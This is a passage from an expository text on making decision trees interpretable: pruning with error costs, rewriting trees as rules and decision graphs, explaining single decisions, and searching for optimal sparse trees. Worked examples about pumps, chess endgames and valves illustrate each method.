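The fifth leaf covers positions that are impossible on a real board because pieces share a square. It is included because there are 2,940 of these positions, compared with 1,120 blocked attacks. A programmer checking a database may want that test, but a chess player has no use for it, and about two-thirds of all positions have to go through it. On positions where the three pieces are on different squares, the four-leaf tree is already 99.55% accurate.

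An analyst can find such gaps by listing the cases on which the short tree and the full tree disagree and grouping them by the leaf they reach in the full tree. Because the full tree is correct, the path to each of these leaves describes exactly which cases the short tree gets wrong. An expert can then judge whether those cases matter. If the attributes on the path are obscure, she may need to see example cases instead.

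Where errors differ in seriousness, the program can count costs instead of errors. Pruned to three leaves, the five-leaf pump tree makes only two errors, but both are hot pumps that it allows to keep running. Suppose that missing a necessary stop is as bad as 50 needless stops, and that each leaf takes the cheaper class instead of the more common one:

| Leaves | Fewest errors | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
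| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 17 | 83 |

The lowest-cost four-leaf tree stops every hot pump that vibrates at 3 to 7 mm/s. It makes three errors, one more than the three-leaf tree, but all three are needless stops. The figure of 50 is invented, and in practice the engineer would have to supply the real one.

The tables still work with costs because the cost of a tree is the sum of the costs in its branches. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) establishes exactly which goals a program can pursue one branch at a time, and presents a framework that can combine several such goals and limits. A cap on the number of missed stops qualifies, since those also add up across branches, and so does the average path length. The number of different attributes in the tree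 does not simply add up, because two branches may test the same one.

### The short tree first, the exceptions afterwards

Knuth advised telling the student a lie and then correcting it. Someone who is given only the four-leaf chess tree never gets the correction. She could instead learn the short tree first and then learn about blocked attacks.

Experiments on how people learn categories give this order some support. In *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, one group of young adults saw exceptions from the start and another saw them later. The early group classified exceptions less accurately than cases that followed the rule. *Bringing the Reading Sciences Into the Classroom* describes a similar experiment with pictures of flowers. Delaying the exceptions helped adults learn the categories significantly better and also recognise the exceptions better.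 People who see an exception too soon may mistake it for the rule and have to unlearn it.

The participants were sorting pictures, not reading trees, and both groups eventually saw the exceptions. The results therefore favour delaying the exceptions over presenting everything at once, but don't support leaving them out. Delay also has drawbacks when an exception is common or dangerous. The three reading programmes examined in *Bringing the Reading Sciences Into the Classroom* all teach irregular words fairly early, and an engineer should learn about hot pumps before her first shift.

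The chess position is legal after all if the white king stands between the rook and the black king. This exception is short in words, but the tree needs six tests to express it, three for files and three for ranks. In each set, one test checks whether the white king is on the same line, and the other two check whether it blocks the rook from one side or the other.

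## Rewriting a tree as rules, exceptions or a graph

Trees express some simple facts, like the one about the blocked rook, clumsily, however well a program chooses the tests. Suppose that a shop gives a refund if the customer has a receipt and the item is unopened, or if the item is faulty and under warranty. As a tree, the policy looks like this:

```
receipt?
  yes: unopened?
         yes: refund
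         no:  faulty?
                yes: under warranty?
                       yes: refund
                       no:  refuse
                no:  refuse
  no:  faulty?
         yes: under warranty?
                yes: refund
                no:  refuse
         no:  refuse
```

This takes six tests and seven leaves. The questions about faults and warranty appear twice because two paths in a tree cannot share a branch. Any policy of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" has the same problem, and adding pairs of conditions quickly makes it worse. Three pairs need 14 tests, and ten need 2,046. Pruning does not help, because removing any branch would cause errors.

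Two rules with two conditions each express the whole policy: refund if there is a receipt and the item is unopened, and refund if the item is faulty and under warranty. Otherwise, refuse. Each further pair of conditions adds only one rule.

### Turning paths into rules

Every path in a tree is already a rule, though often a long one. Quinlan published a procedure in 1987 for shortening these rules and discarding the ones that are not needed:

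1. Write each path as a rule, with the tests as conditions and the leaf's class as the conclusion.
2. For each condition, compare the rule with and without it on the training cases. The comparison uses a certainty factor, an estimate of how often the rule is right. If the certainty factor does not fall without the condition, the condition is unnecessary.
3. If it does fall, use Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the condition would be to separate the classes this well by chance. If chance is a reasonable explanation, the condition is unnecessary too.
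4. Remove the least useful condition and repeat until every remaining condition matters.
5. Look at all the rules together, and remove any rule whose absence would not add errors on the training cases. Cases that match no rule get the most common class.

For example, one path in the engineer's five-leaf pump tree becomes a rule that stops a pump if vibration is at least 3 mm/s, vibration is at most 7 mm/s, the temperature is at least 60 °C and vibration is at least 5 mm/s. Two of the 100 pumps meet all four conditions, and both have to stop.

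The program drops the condition "at least 3" because it adds nothing to "at least 5". To judge the other conditions, it needs data about the pumps that the tree doesn't show. Suppose 12 of the 15 pumps vibrating above 7 mm/s are also hot. Without "at most 7", the rule covers those 12 as well as the original two. All 14 have to stop, so the rule is as reliable as before and the program drops "at most 7" too.

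The temperature condition has to stay in the rule. Suppose that eight of the cool pumps that can keep running vibrate at 5 to 7 mm/s, so that 25 pumps in total vibrate at 5 mm/s or more. All 14 hot ones have to stop, but only three of the 11 cool ones do. If temperature made no difference, the probability that all eight pumps that can keep running would be cool is C(11, 8)/C(25, 8) = 0.00015 by Fisher's test. The vibration condition also has to stay, because some hot pumps vibrate less and run safely. The finished rule is "stop if the pump is hot and vibrates at 5 mm/s or more".

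The order in which conditions are removed matters. While "at most 7" was still in the rule, only ten pumps were relevant to the temperature condition. Two were hot and had to stop, and eight were cool and could run. The probability of this split by chance is 1/45, or 2.2%, so a program with a 1% threshold would have removed the temperature condition. Removing the unnecessary "at most 7" first gave the program more evidence for keeping the temperature condition.

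The rest of the tree simplifies in the same way. Most pumps can run, so "run" is the default and needs no rules. That leaves two rules, "stop if vibration is above 7 mm/s" and "stop if the pump is hot and vibrates at 5 mm/s or more". They classify all 100 pumps correctly, and the engineer no longer has to combine three vibration tests in her head.

### Quinlan's thyroid rules

Quinlan applied the procedure to a thyroid tree with 27 leaves. Dropping conditions left 13 rules, because paths that differ only in unnecessary tests can become the same rule. Dropping whole rules then left four. On 972 new cases, the four rules made 13 errors and the tree made 14, so the much simpler rule set was about as accurate as the tree.

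Rules also make it possible to combine trees, because lists of rules can simply be put together, while trees are hard to merge into one readable tree. Quinlan pooled the rules from ten thyroid trees and had the program select from them. It kept five rules, which made only eight errors on the same 972 cases. This makes sense because a greedy method fixes each tree's first test, and a good rule that does not begin with that test may turn up only in another tree.

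C4.5 includes a rule maker that follows the same outline with different criteria. It drops a condition if doing so does not raise the rule's predicted error rate, which it estimates with the same upper limit as in C4.5's pruning. It then chooses a set of rules for each class by description length. Finally, it orders the classes, starting with the one whose rules cause the fewest false alarms. The default is the class with the most training cases that no rule covers.

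The two criteria can give different results for the same condition. In the thyroid tree, the test on referral source separates one patient with hypothyroidism from two without. This would happen by chance one time in three, so Fisher's test gives no reason to keep the condition. C4.5 would keep it, because the rule's predicted error rate is 75% with the condition and 91% without it. The rule is nearly worthless either way, and removing it is left to the later step, which judges whole rules.

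### What the reader needs besides the rules

Each case follows exactly one path through a tree, but it may match several rules or none. A rule set therefore needs instructions for both situations.

The two pump rules overlap harmlessly, since a hot pump vibrating at 8 mm/s matches both and the conclusion of both is to stop it. Rules from different trees can conflict. The engineer's other tree, about bearings and oil, yields the rule "run if the bearing is new and the oil is clean". A pump with a new bearing and clean oil that vibrates at 6 mm/s at 70 °C matches both this rule and the rule for hot pumps. None of the 100 training pumps was like this, so the training cases don't show which rule is right. Quinlan's program follows the rule with the higher certainty factor. If the estimate of that factor gives more credit to rules supported by more cases, the program would choose "run", which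 is supported by 50 pumps against 14. An engineer would probably want the opposite, but she would have to know how the program resolves conflicts to notice the problem.

A fixed order removes the conflict, but then a rule can no longer be understood by itself. The third rule in a list applies only if its conditions hold and neither of the first two rules applies. When *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) measures the size of an explanation for a decision from an ordered list, it counts the conditions of the rule that applied and those of every earlier rule, because the explanation has to include why the earlier rules did not apply. If no rule applies, the explanation is the whole model.

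The pump rules do worse than the tree by this measure if we count only conditions. A person has to check one condition for the 15 pumps that vibrate above 7 mm/s and all three for the other 85, which averages 2.7 per pump, compared with 1.5 tests for the tree. This overstates the work a little, because a person can see at a glance that a quiet pump fails both rules. But it fits the finding that people can read a tree at least as accurately as a much shorter rule list. Rules save more effort for someone reviewing the whole model than for someone who classifies ordinary cases all day.

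### Exceptions and shared branches

People often state a general rule and then its exceptions, as in "the rook gives check along its file unless something is in the way". Ripple-down rules, which Compton and Jansen introduced in 1990, have this form. Gaines describes them as a generalisation of binary decision trees. A node can test several conditions at once, and an internal node can hold a conclusion, which applies if the case stops there.

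This form is easy to correct. If the engineer finds that the model lets a pump run when it should not, she attaches an exception to the wrong conclusion. The exception applies only to cases that reach that conclusion, so it cannot change decisions elsewhere. But if an exception applies in several places, she has to add it to each one, so the repetition that makes trees hard to read can come back.

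Decision graphs deal with repetition directly by letting branches join. In the refund policy, customers without a receipt and customers with an opened item can both go on to the same question about faults:

```
1. receipt?         yes: go to 2      no: go to 3
2. unopened?        yes: refund       no: go to 3
3. faulty?          yes: go to 4      no: refuse
4. under warranty?  yes: refund       no: refuse
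```

This takes four tests instead of six, and a policy with ten pairs of conditions takes 20 instead of 2,046. In the early 1990s, Oliver and Kohavi both developed programs that learn such graphs from data. In Kohavi's version, every path tests the attributes in the same order, each at most once.

A graph is easy to follow from the first question to a decision, but it is harder to work out which cases reach a given node. In a tree, a reader can list all the conditions that the cases at a node meet. At question 3 in the graph, she knows only that the customer lacks a receipt or has opened the item. That is enough for the refund policy, but in a large graph with many joins, it could be difficult to say what the cases at a node have in common.

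Gaines combined the two ideas in what he called exception directed acyclic graphs. "Directed acyclic" means that the arrows never lead back to an earlier node. To classify a case, the reader starts at the top and follows each path for as long as its conditions hold. Each conclusion on a path replaces the one before it, so the last one reached is the result for that path. Ordinary trees and rules are special cases of these graphs.

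### Rook against knight, rewritten

Gaines tested these graphs on Quinlan's rook-against-knight endgame, which has 647 cases and a 20-leaf tree. C4.5's rule maker turned the tree into 15 rules, nine for "safe" and six for "lost". The rules were hardly an improvement, because the six for "lost" have five conditions each and all share the first three.

Gaines's program, Induct, made "safe" the default and wrote the shared conditions only once. With the attribute names spelled out, the result is:

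```
safe, unless
  black king, rook and knight are in line, and
  the rook bears on the black king, and
  the rook bears on the knight, and
  (black king to knight is 3, or knight to white king is 1), and
  (black king to rook is 2 or 3, or rook to white king is 1):
    lost
```

The default covers 613 cases and the exception covers 34. The tree was so repetitive because each of the two bracketed lines joins alternatives with "or", and a tree has to repeat the second line for each way of satisfying the first.

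They also make sense in chess terms. The first bracket means roughly that White can take the knight safely, because the black king is too far away to defend it or the white king supports the capture. The second means that Black cannot take the rook, for similar reasons. The distances that looked arbitrary in the tree come in pairs, and a player could name each pair.

This graph, which Gaines called logically equivalent to the tree, matches it on all 647 cases in the data but not on all 648 combinations of attribute values. The brackets allow 5 × 7 = 35 combinations to be lost, and the tree allows only 34. They differ on the combination in which all four distances are 1, which is missing from the data. The tree separates a king-to-knight distance of 1 from a distance of 2 partly to handle a situation that never arises.

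Induct also produced a version with exceptions to exceptions. The default, "safe", covers 603 cases. An exception classifies 30 of the others as lost, an exception to that classifies ten as safe, and a final exception classifies four as lost. This version has fewer alternatives in brackets, but the reader must track three nested "unless" clauses. Gaines thought the drawings of both versions were clearer than the sentences.

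### Shapiro's endgame without the experts' structure

The harder test was Shapiro's endgame with the pawn on a7. Shapiro's experts had divided it into nine small problems, each with its own tree, for a total of 122 nodes. Gaines replaced each tree with an exception graph and merged the nine graphs into one. He then used Induct to learn a graph directly from the 3,196 combinations of attribute values, without the division into nine problems.

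The directly learned graph and the merged one were largely the same in their upper parts. Induct even regrouped the conditions for a delayed skewer. It also added the condition that the white king must not already be in check, which Gaines thought the experts had probably intended. The two graphs differed mainly in 53 rare exceptions. Gaines concluded that the experts' knowledge was mostly in the attributes they had defined, and less in how they had divided up the problem.

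If he is right, the missing intermediate concepts are less of an obstacle than Shapiro's flat trees suggest, because a program can recover some of the grouping from the data. But the program doesn't name the groups, so the reader sees a box with several conditions in it and has to recognise that they describe a skewer. Induct also left out the attribute for stalemate, one of the most familiar ideas in the game to a player, because other conditions happen to cover all 47 combinations for which the merged graph uses it.

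Gaines based his claim that these graphs are comprehensible on their size. He called the small ones "substantially smaller and hence easier to understand", but reported no test with chess players. In the longer version of the paper, he wrote that chess experts still had to examine the exceptions. He also wrote that confirming his conclusions would take many similar studies.

Size is not a strong argument for the larger graph. This graph, which was learned directly, contains a little over 40 conditions, while Shapiro's flat trees averaged about 47 tests. It does compare well with the 553 rules that Duce, a program by Stephen Muggleton, produced for the same endgame. If players do find the graph easier than the flat trees, the reason must be the way it groups the conditions and separates common cases from rare ones.

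### Explaining a single decision

A person who asks about one decision does not need the whole model in a new form. The usual explanation is the path that the case followed, but a path can contain tests that made no difference. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give an example from noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The tree comes from a program designed to find small and accurate trees, and it predicts whether X has won:

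```
X in the centre?
  yes: win
  no:  X top left?
         yes: X bottom left?
                yes: win
                no:  X top right?
                       yes: win
                       no:  no win
         no:  X bottom right?
                no:  no win
                yes: X bottom left?
                       yes: win
                       no:  X top right?
                              yes: win
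                              no:  no win
```

Take a board with X in the bottom right and top right, but not in the centre or the other two corners. It passes five tests and ends at "win". To find out which of them matter, a program compares the board with each path that leads to "no win" and notes where they conflict:

| Path to "no win" | Squares on which the board conflicts with it |
|---|---|
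| Not centre, not top left, not bottom right | Bottom right |
| Not centre, not top left, bottom right, not bottom left, not top right | Top right |
| Not centre, top left, not bottom left, not top right | Top left, top right |

The explanation has to include at least one conflict from each row, because otherwise the board could have ended at "no win". The bottom-right and top-right squares are enough, because the tree predicts a win whatever is on the other three squares.

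The shorter explanation also makes a flaw in the tree easier to see. X needs the middle-right square as well as the two corners to complete the right column, but the tree never tests that square. A player told that two corners are enough would spot this immediately, but might miss it in a list of five conditions.

The same table shows what would change the decision. Removing X from either the bottom right or the top right would be enough.

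Better learning programs cannot eliminate redundant tests. Izza and colleagues proved this with a function that is true if any of m attributes is true. Every correct tree for this function has a path that tests all m attributes and finds only the last one true, although that last test alone guarantees the class. They also showed that a tree has no redundant tests only if every condition on every path is needed to guarantee that path's class, and they expect such trees to be very rare.

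In practice, redundancy was common. Izza and colleagues grew trees with two programs on a large collection of public data sets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's had at least one redundant attribute. They also took 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, including the original books on CART and C4.5, and all 24 had such paths. In a tree of depth six for Shapiro's rook endgame (publicly archived as "kr-vs-kp"), 20 of the 25 paths had redundant attributes, and on average a third of the attributes on those paths were unnecessary.

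Very deep trees gave the most striking results. One path in a thyroid tree had 40 tests, but five or six attributes explained the decision. Part of this difference arises because the deep trees tested some attributes repeatedly, while each attribute counts only once in the explanation.

Shortening a path takes little computing time. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper on the same problem, described a quick check that removes one condition and tests whether a path to another class has become possible. Izza and colleagues needed less than half a second to shorten all the paths of a tree grown by the slower of their two learning programs, which took 70 seconds on average to grow each tree. Shortening guarantees an explanation from which nothing more can be removed, but not the shortest one, which is much harder to find. *ExplAIner* (2026) proves that no formula in FOIL, a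 logic for asking questions about classifiers, can define the shortest explanation for all trees. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses a single logic-programming framework to produce several kinds of explanation for trees and for collections of trees.

A decision can also have many irreducible explanations. Izza and colleagues found a path of ten tests with 39 such explanations, each using two to four attributes. A program that returns the first one it finds may give a doctor an explanation that uses the referral source when one that uses a hormone level would have worked as well. These experiments show that the explanations are shorter and logically sufficient, but none involved readers, so the benefit to doctors remains a plausible assumption.

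### Explanations that are almost always right

Some explanations are too long even after a program has removed every redundant condition. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) allows approximate explanations, which use fewer conditions but may leave the decision slightly uncertain. The user sets a threshold, such as 95%, and the conditions must lead to the same class for at least that share of the possible combinations of values for the other attributes. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that finding the smallest such explanation is intractable in general, but feasible if each part of the tree shares few attributes with the rest.

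If the threshold is too low, the explanation is uninformative. In the noughts and crosses tree, "X is top right" leads to "win" in 14 of the 16 ways to fill in the other four squares, or 87.5%. With a threshold of 85%, that condition alone would count as an explanation. But the tree predicts a win for 25 of the 32 combinations overall, or 78%, so the condition adds little. With a threshold of 75%, the explanation would contain no conditions and be no more useful than the one-leaf pump tree.

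### Growing trees with short explanations in mind

Another option is to grow a tree whose paths have short explanations from the start. In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) aim to use few different attributes on each path. In one example, CART's explanation for a large group of cases had conditions on three attributes, while their tree explained a similar group by requiring only that attribute D11 lie between −0.01 and 0.03.

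Their program scores tests much as CART does, and lower scores are better. If the path has already used an attribute, the program multiplies that attribute's score by 0.97, which changes the choice only when scores are close. For example, the program would normally choose a new attribute with a score of 0.200 over a familiar one with 0.205, but the adjustment lowers the familiar one's score to 0.199, so the program chooses it instead.

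This change reduced the average number of attributes per explanation from 3.97 with CART to 2.93 over 20 data sets, with depth limited to six. Accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 82.2% for CART. For credit card defaults, the number of attributes fell from 4.29 to 1.45 with no loss of accuracy. For poker hands it fell from 4.30 to 1.80, but accuracy dropped from 55.0% to 52.9%, so an analyst still has to check the effect on accuracy in each case.

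Using fewer attributes could require much deeper trees. Souza and colleagues proved that, for n cases, some tree always has the smallest possible explanations and a depth of at most log₂ n plus twice the minimum depth. With 1,000 cases and a minimum depth of six, this allows a depth of 22, which many readers would find hard to follow. In the experiments, the maximum depths were similar to CART's, partly because depth was limited to six. *Decision trees with short explainable rules* (Cicalese and Laber, 2025) develops the theory further.

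### Rewriting the whole tree exactly

Quinlan's rules may classify a case differently from the tree they came from. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to rewrite a tree without changing any decision. The program writes each path to "yes" as a list of conditions and joins the lists with "or". It then uses a 1950s method for simplifying logic circuits to find the shortest equivalent formula. It does the same for the paths to "no".

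The formula has no order of tests, and much of the order in a tree is arbitrary, as with "sheltered" and "soaked" in the umbrella tree. McTavish and colleagues looked at trees that are nearly as good as the best one and counted how many make the same decisions in every case. For a data set on reoffending, there were 12,785 such trees on average, but only 2,135 different ways of deciding. For a data set on shopping coupons, there were 666 trees and 55 ways of deciding. An expert who objects to the order of the tests in one of these trees may therefore be objecting to something that doesn't affect its decisions.

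Removing the order also helps when information is missing. A customer who doesn't remember whether she has a receipt cannot get past the first question of the refund tree. The formula shows that she gets her money back anyway if the item is faulty and under warranty.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) proves that for some trees the simplification takes time and memory exponential in the size of the tree. It also shows that a program can quickly answer the main practical questions from the tree itself, such as whether two trees always agree or which conditions are enough for a decision. This works well for software, but a person who wants to read the whole model still needs the formula. McTavish and colleagues expect the simplification to be fast for trees with few leaves, which are also the trees people are most likely to read.

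The noughts and crosses tree is small enough to rewrite by hand. Its five paths to "win" become five short rules, and its three paths to "no win" become two:

- No win if X is missing from the centre, top left and bottom right.
- No win if X is missing from the centre, top right and bottom left.

Each rule describes a diagonal, so the seven tests and eight leaves reduce to one condition. The tree predicts a win if X has at least one square on each diagonal. A player can see from this why the tree is 83% accurate and where it goes wrong. Every line of three has a square on each diagonal, so the tree never misses a win for X, and all its mistakes are boards on which X has a square on each diagonal but no three in a row. The program can produce the two rules, but someone who knows the board has to recognize that they describe diagonals.

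## Searching for the smallest accurate tree

Pruning and rewriting start from a finished tree, which a program has usually grown one test at a time. A poor first test affects everything below it, and these methods can only partly correct this. A program can instead search the possible trees for one that is both small and accurate.

### How a greedy program misses a small tree

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 records of a pipe with two valves. The flow is normal when exactly one valve is open and faulty when both are open or both are closed. Each of the four combinations occurs 250 times. The night crew sets the valves wrongly more often, so 60% of the 500 night records are faults, compared with 40% of the 500 day records.

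A test on either valve alone has an information gain of zero, as with the two attributes in the eight-case pruning example. The shift has a gain of 0.029 bits, so a greedy program tests it first. Within each shift, each valve alone still has no gain. If the program stops here, its tree has two leaves and makes 400 errors. If it continues, it has to test both valves separately for each shift, which takes seven tests and eight leaves in total.

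A tree that ignores the shift is half the size and makes no errors:

```
valve A open?
  yes: valve B open?
         yes: fault     (250)
         no:  normal    (250)
  no:  valve B open?
         yes: normal    (250)
         no:  fault     (250)
```

Replacing branches with leaves cannot turn the larger tree into this one, because the shift test is at the top. Raising a branch to replace that test would work, but only because each branch happens to be correct for both shifts.

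*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a similar contrast on Monk 2, a standard test problem. CART's tree has 16 leaves, while GOSDT, the search program that *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* introduced, produces a tree with nine.

### What a leaf has to save

To search for the best tree, a program needs a score that covers both accuracy and size. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, used

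score = error rate + λ × number of leaves

where a lower score is better and the analyst chooses the penalty λ. With 1,000 cases and a penalty of 0.005, a leaf costs as much as five errors, so an extra leaf has to save more than five to pay for itself. The possible trees for the valve records score as follows:

| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 1 | 500 | 0.505 |
| Shift only | 2 | 400 | 0.410 |
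| Shift, then both valves | 8 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Both valves | 4 | 0 | 0.020 |

Cost-complexity pruning makes the same trade between errors and leaves, but only among the cuts of one existing tree.

A test can be worth adding even if it prevents too few errors on its own to justify the extra leaf. Testing valve A alone prevents no errors, but the three valve tests together add three leaves and prevent 500 errors. Hu and colleagues' program therefore keeps such a test as long as at least one of the new leaves can be split further.

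The penalty also rules out tests on very small groups. With two classes, a leaf is wrong for at most half its cases, so splitting a group of n cases saves at most n/2 errors. If the penalty for each leaf equals five errors, every test in an optimal tree must receive at least ten cases. In Quinlan's thyroid tree, the test on referral source saved one error among 2,514 patients, so any penalty above 0.0004 would remove it. A five-error penalty would also rule out a leaf for a dangerous fault that affects only four pumps in 1,000. An analyst can prevent this by giving missed faults more weight, which GOSDT allows.

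### Ruling out trees without building them

Finding the best tree within a size limit is NP-hard, and the number of candidates grows fast with depth. For ten yes-or-no attributes, Hu and colleagues counted 1,000 trees of depth up to two, 5.3 million of depth up to three and about 9 × 10²⁰ of depth up to four.

Dynamic programming avoids much of the repeated work. Bohanec and Bratko used it to find the best cuts in one tree, and exact search applies it to all possible trees. The best way to classify a group of cases does not depend on how they reached a node. Testing for the night shift and then for an open valve A selects the same records as testing in the opposite order, so the program solves that group once and stores the answer. For a group S out of N cases,

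best(S) = the smaller of
- λ + (errors if S becomes a leaf) / N
- the lowest value of best(S_yes) + best(S_no) over all possible tests

where S_yes and S_no are the two groups that a test produces. An earlier program, DL8.5, stored each answer under the list of conditions that led to the group. GOSDT stores it under the cases themselves, so it also saves work when two quite different lists of conditions select the same patients.

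Bounds let the program discard whole families of trees. Suppose it has found the four-leaf valve tree, with a score of 0.020, and is considering trees that test the shift first. If the tree leaves either shift as a leaf, that leaf makes 200 errors, and the score is at least 0.200 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.210. If the tree splits both shifts, it has at least four leaves, and the score is at least 0.020. So no tree that starts with the shift can beat the valve tree, and the program can discard them all without building any.

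The errors in finished leaves plus the penalty for the leaves so far give a lower bound on the score, because further growth cannot reduce either part. The program can raise the bound if some cases have identical attributes but different classes, since every tree must misclassify some of them. If the user stops GOSDT early, it reports the gap between its best tree's score and the lower bound, which is the most that any other tree could improve on that score. CART and C4.5 don't report this gap.

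### From hundreds of cases to a million

Researchers have tried to optimise whole trees since the 1970s, but for decades they could handle only small problems. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) traces the later progress. Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn used general-purpose optimisation software in 2017, but they limited their tests on artificial data to 100 cases or to trees of depth two. On larger problems, the software ran out of time before proving it had found the best tree.

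Specialised programs handled much larger problems. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical limit at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no attributes for a search of about ten minutes. In a 2026 version of their paper, van der Linden and colleagues tested STreeD, a dynamic programming method, on artificial data. It found optimal trees of depth four within minutes for 100,000 cases with 250 attributes and for a million cases with 150 attributes. For 100,000 cases with 300 attributes, it took more than two hours.

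Each possible threshold on a numerical measurement becomes a separate yes-or-no attribute, so the number of attributes grows quickly. One shortcut is to ignore thresholds between neighbouring cases of the same class. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* proves that this shortcut can exclude the best tree. In its example, the highest possible training accuracy falls from 93.5% to 92.2%.

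Another shortcut is to take the thresholds from a more complex model. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) used a collection of one-test trees to guide GOSDT on data about reoffending and credit. GOSDT then generally reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial program for optimal trees.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, gave up the guarantee of finding the best tree in return for speed. They found that the tests near the top of a good tree are the ones that most need a full search, while greedy choices near the leaves lose little. Their program, SPLIT, works in two stages:

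1. Search all combinations of tests in the top few levels, scoring each by the greedy tree that would complete it.
2. Keep the best top section and replace each greedy branch below it with an optimal one.

A faster version, LicketySPLIT, tries every first test, completes each tree greedily and keeps the first test that gives the best result. It then repeats this in each branch. On the valve records it would find the four-leaf tree, because valve B separates the classes perfectly once valve A is at the top. It could still fail if faults depended on whether an odd number of three valves were open, because after the first test no remaining valve would help on its own. SPLIT would find that pattern by searching the top two levels together.

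For trees of depth five, doubling the number of attributes multiplies the worst-case work by about 32 for a full search, eight for SPLIT and four for LicketySPLIT. On 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT needed about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about ten and LicketySPLIT usually about one. Their trees scored similarly on new cases. When the penalty on tree size was so high that the best tree was tiny, all three programs finished in about a second, and GOSDT was sometimes the fastest.

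### Optimal and greedy trees compared

Babbar and colleagues proved that, for any depth limit, there are data on which a greedy tree does little better than guessing while SPLIT is almost always right. Such data may be rare in practice. Van der Linden and colleagues made the largest comparison on real data, using 109 two-class data sets and tuning the size of both the optimal and the CART trees.

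With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on new cases, by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large.

This explains why earlier studies disagreed. Bertsimas and Dunn reported a gain of one to two points when both methods had the same depth limit. In a 2021 comparison, Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues often found CART more accurate, but they let it grow to a depth of 30, while their GOSDT trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set.

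Tuning matters because an exact search also fits chance patterns in the training set very well. On small samples from three large data sets, untuned optimal trees were less accurate on new cases than greedy trees of the same depth. When van der Linden and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the tree size, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate. Accuracy was similar whether they tuned the depth, the number of tests or the penalty per leaf.

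An optimal tree is small only if the score being optimized rewards small trees. DL8, a 2007 program that finds optimal trees, was significantly more accurate than a version of C4.5 on nine of 20 data sets and less accurate on one, when both had the same minimum number of cases per leaf. But its trees were 1.5 times as large.

Even with more data, CART needs larger trees than an optimal method to reach the same accuracy. Van der Linden and colleagues generated cases from random trees with a depth of three. With more than 1,000 cases, the optimal method found a perfectly accurate tree with eight leaves, while CART needed 11. When CART's depth was limited to four, one more than the true depth, its accuracy stayed at 98% however many cases it had. With 10,000 training cases from a real data set about electricity, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more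 than a hundred.

Exact search can also minimise errors directly. A greedy program needs a measure such as entropy, because a useful first test may not reduce errors until later tests are added. When van der Linden and colleagues made their exact program minimise entropy instead of errors, its trees were significantly less accurate on new cases.

How much a reader gains from an optimal tree depends on the task. In a 1995 experiment by Murthy and Steven Salzberg with artificial data, the average path length of greedy trees was very close to optimal, but their longest paths were about twice as long as necessary. A technician who classifies ordinary cases by hand may therefore gain little from an optimal tree, while a reviewer who checks every leaf gains more. Van der Linden and colleagues used the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability and did not test the trees on readers.

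### Thousands of trees that are almost as good

The tree with the best score often has many close competitors. Researchers call the trees whose scores are within a chosen margin ε of the best the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

score(T) ≤ best score + ε

McTavish and colleagues listed these sets for trees of depth up to three, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a margin of 0.02. A tree could therefore have two more errors per 100 cases than the best one, or two more leaves with the same number of errors. For a data set of 569 breast tumours, they found 24,052 such trees on average.

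These sets let a domain expert choose among accurate trees. An endocrinologist who objects to a test on referral source could look for a tree without it and see whether one exists and how much worse it scores. She could also look for trees that start with a particular hormone. This is easier than editing a single tree while keeping it accurate, but she would need a program to filter thousands of candidates. McTavish and colleagues and Babbar and colleagues used the sets to measure the importance of attributes, not to help experts choose, so the benefit to experts is reasonable to expect but has not been shown experimentally.

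Listing all the trees takes much longer than finding one. Babbar and colleagues' program RESPLIT speeds this up by searching only the top levels fully. On the bicycle data, it cut the time to build ten sets from about four hours to just over three minutes. In a separate check, 370 of the 380 trees it found belonged to the true set. On the HIV data, only 243 of 460 belonged, though almost all the others missed the margin by no more than 0.01.

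The sets also give a reason not to treat one tree as a description of how the world works. If one tree for reoffending starts with age and another, nearly as accurate, starts with previous offences, the data do not show that age comes first. A slightly different sample or penalty could have made the other tree score best.

### Different trees that make the same decisions

Some trees in a Rashomon set have different structures but always make the same predictions. The 24,052 trees for the breast tumours represented only 4,657 distinct classification rules. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that McTavish and colleagues' method can make mistakes when it checks whether two trees are equivalent, so the exact counts may be off.

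Suppose a pump starts only if the power is on and a switch is closed. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. One tree tests the power and then the switch, and another tests them in the opposite order. The two trees always agree, but a common measure of feature importance gives very different results for them. It uses Gini impurity, CART's measure of how mixed a group is. With two classes, Gini impurity equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in one class.

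| Stage | Average Gini impurity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.375 | |
| After the first test | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.125 |
| After the second test | 0 | 0.25 |

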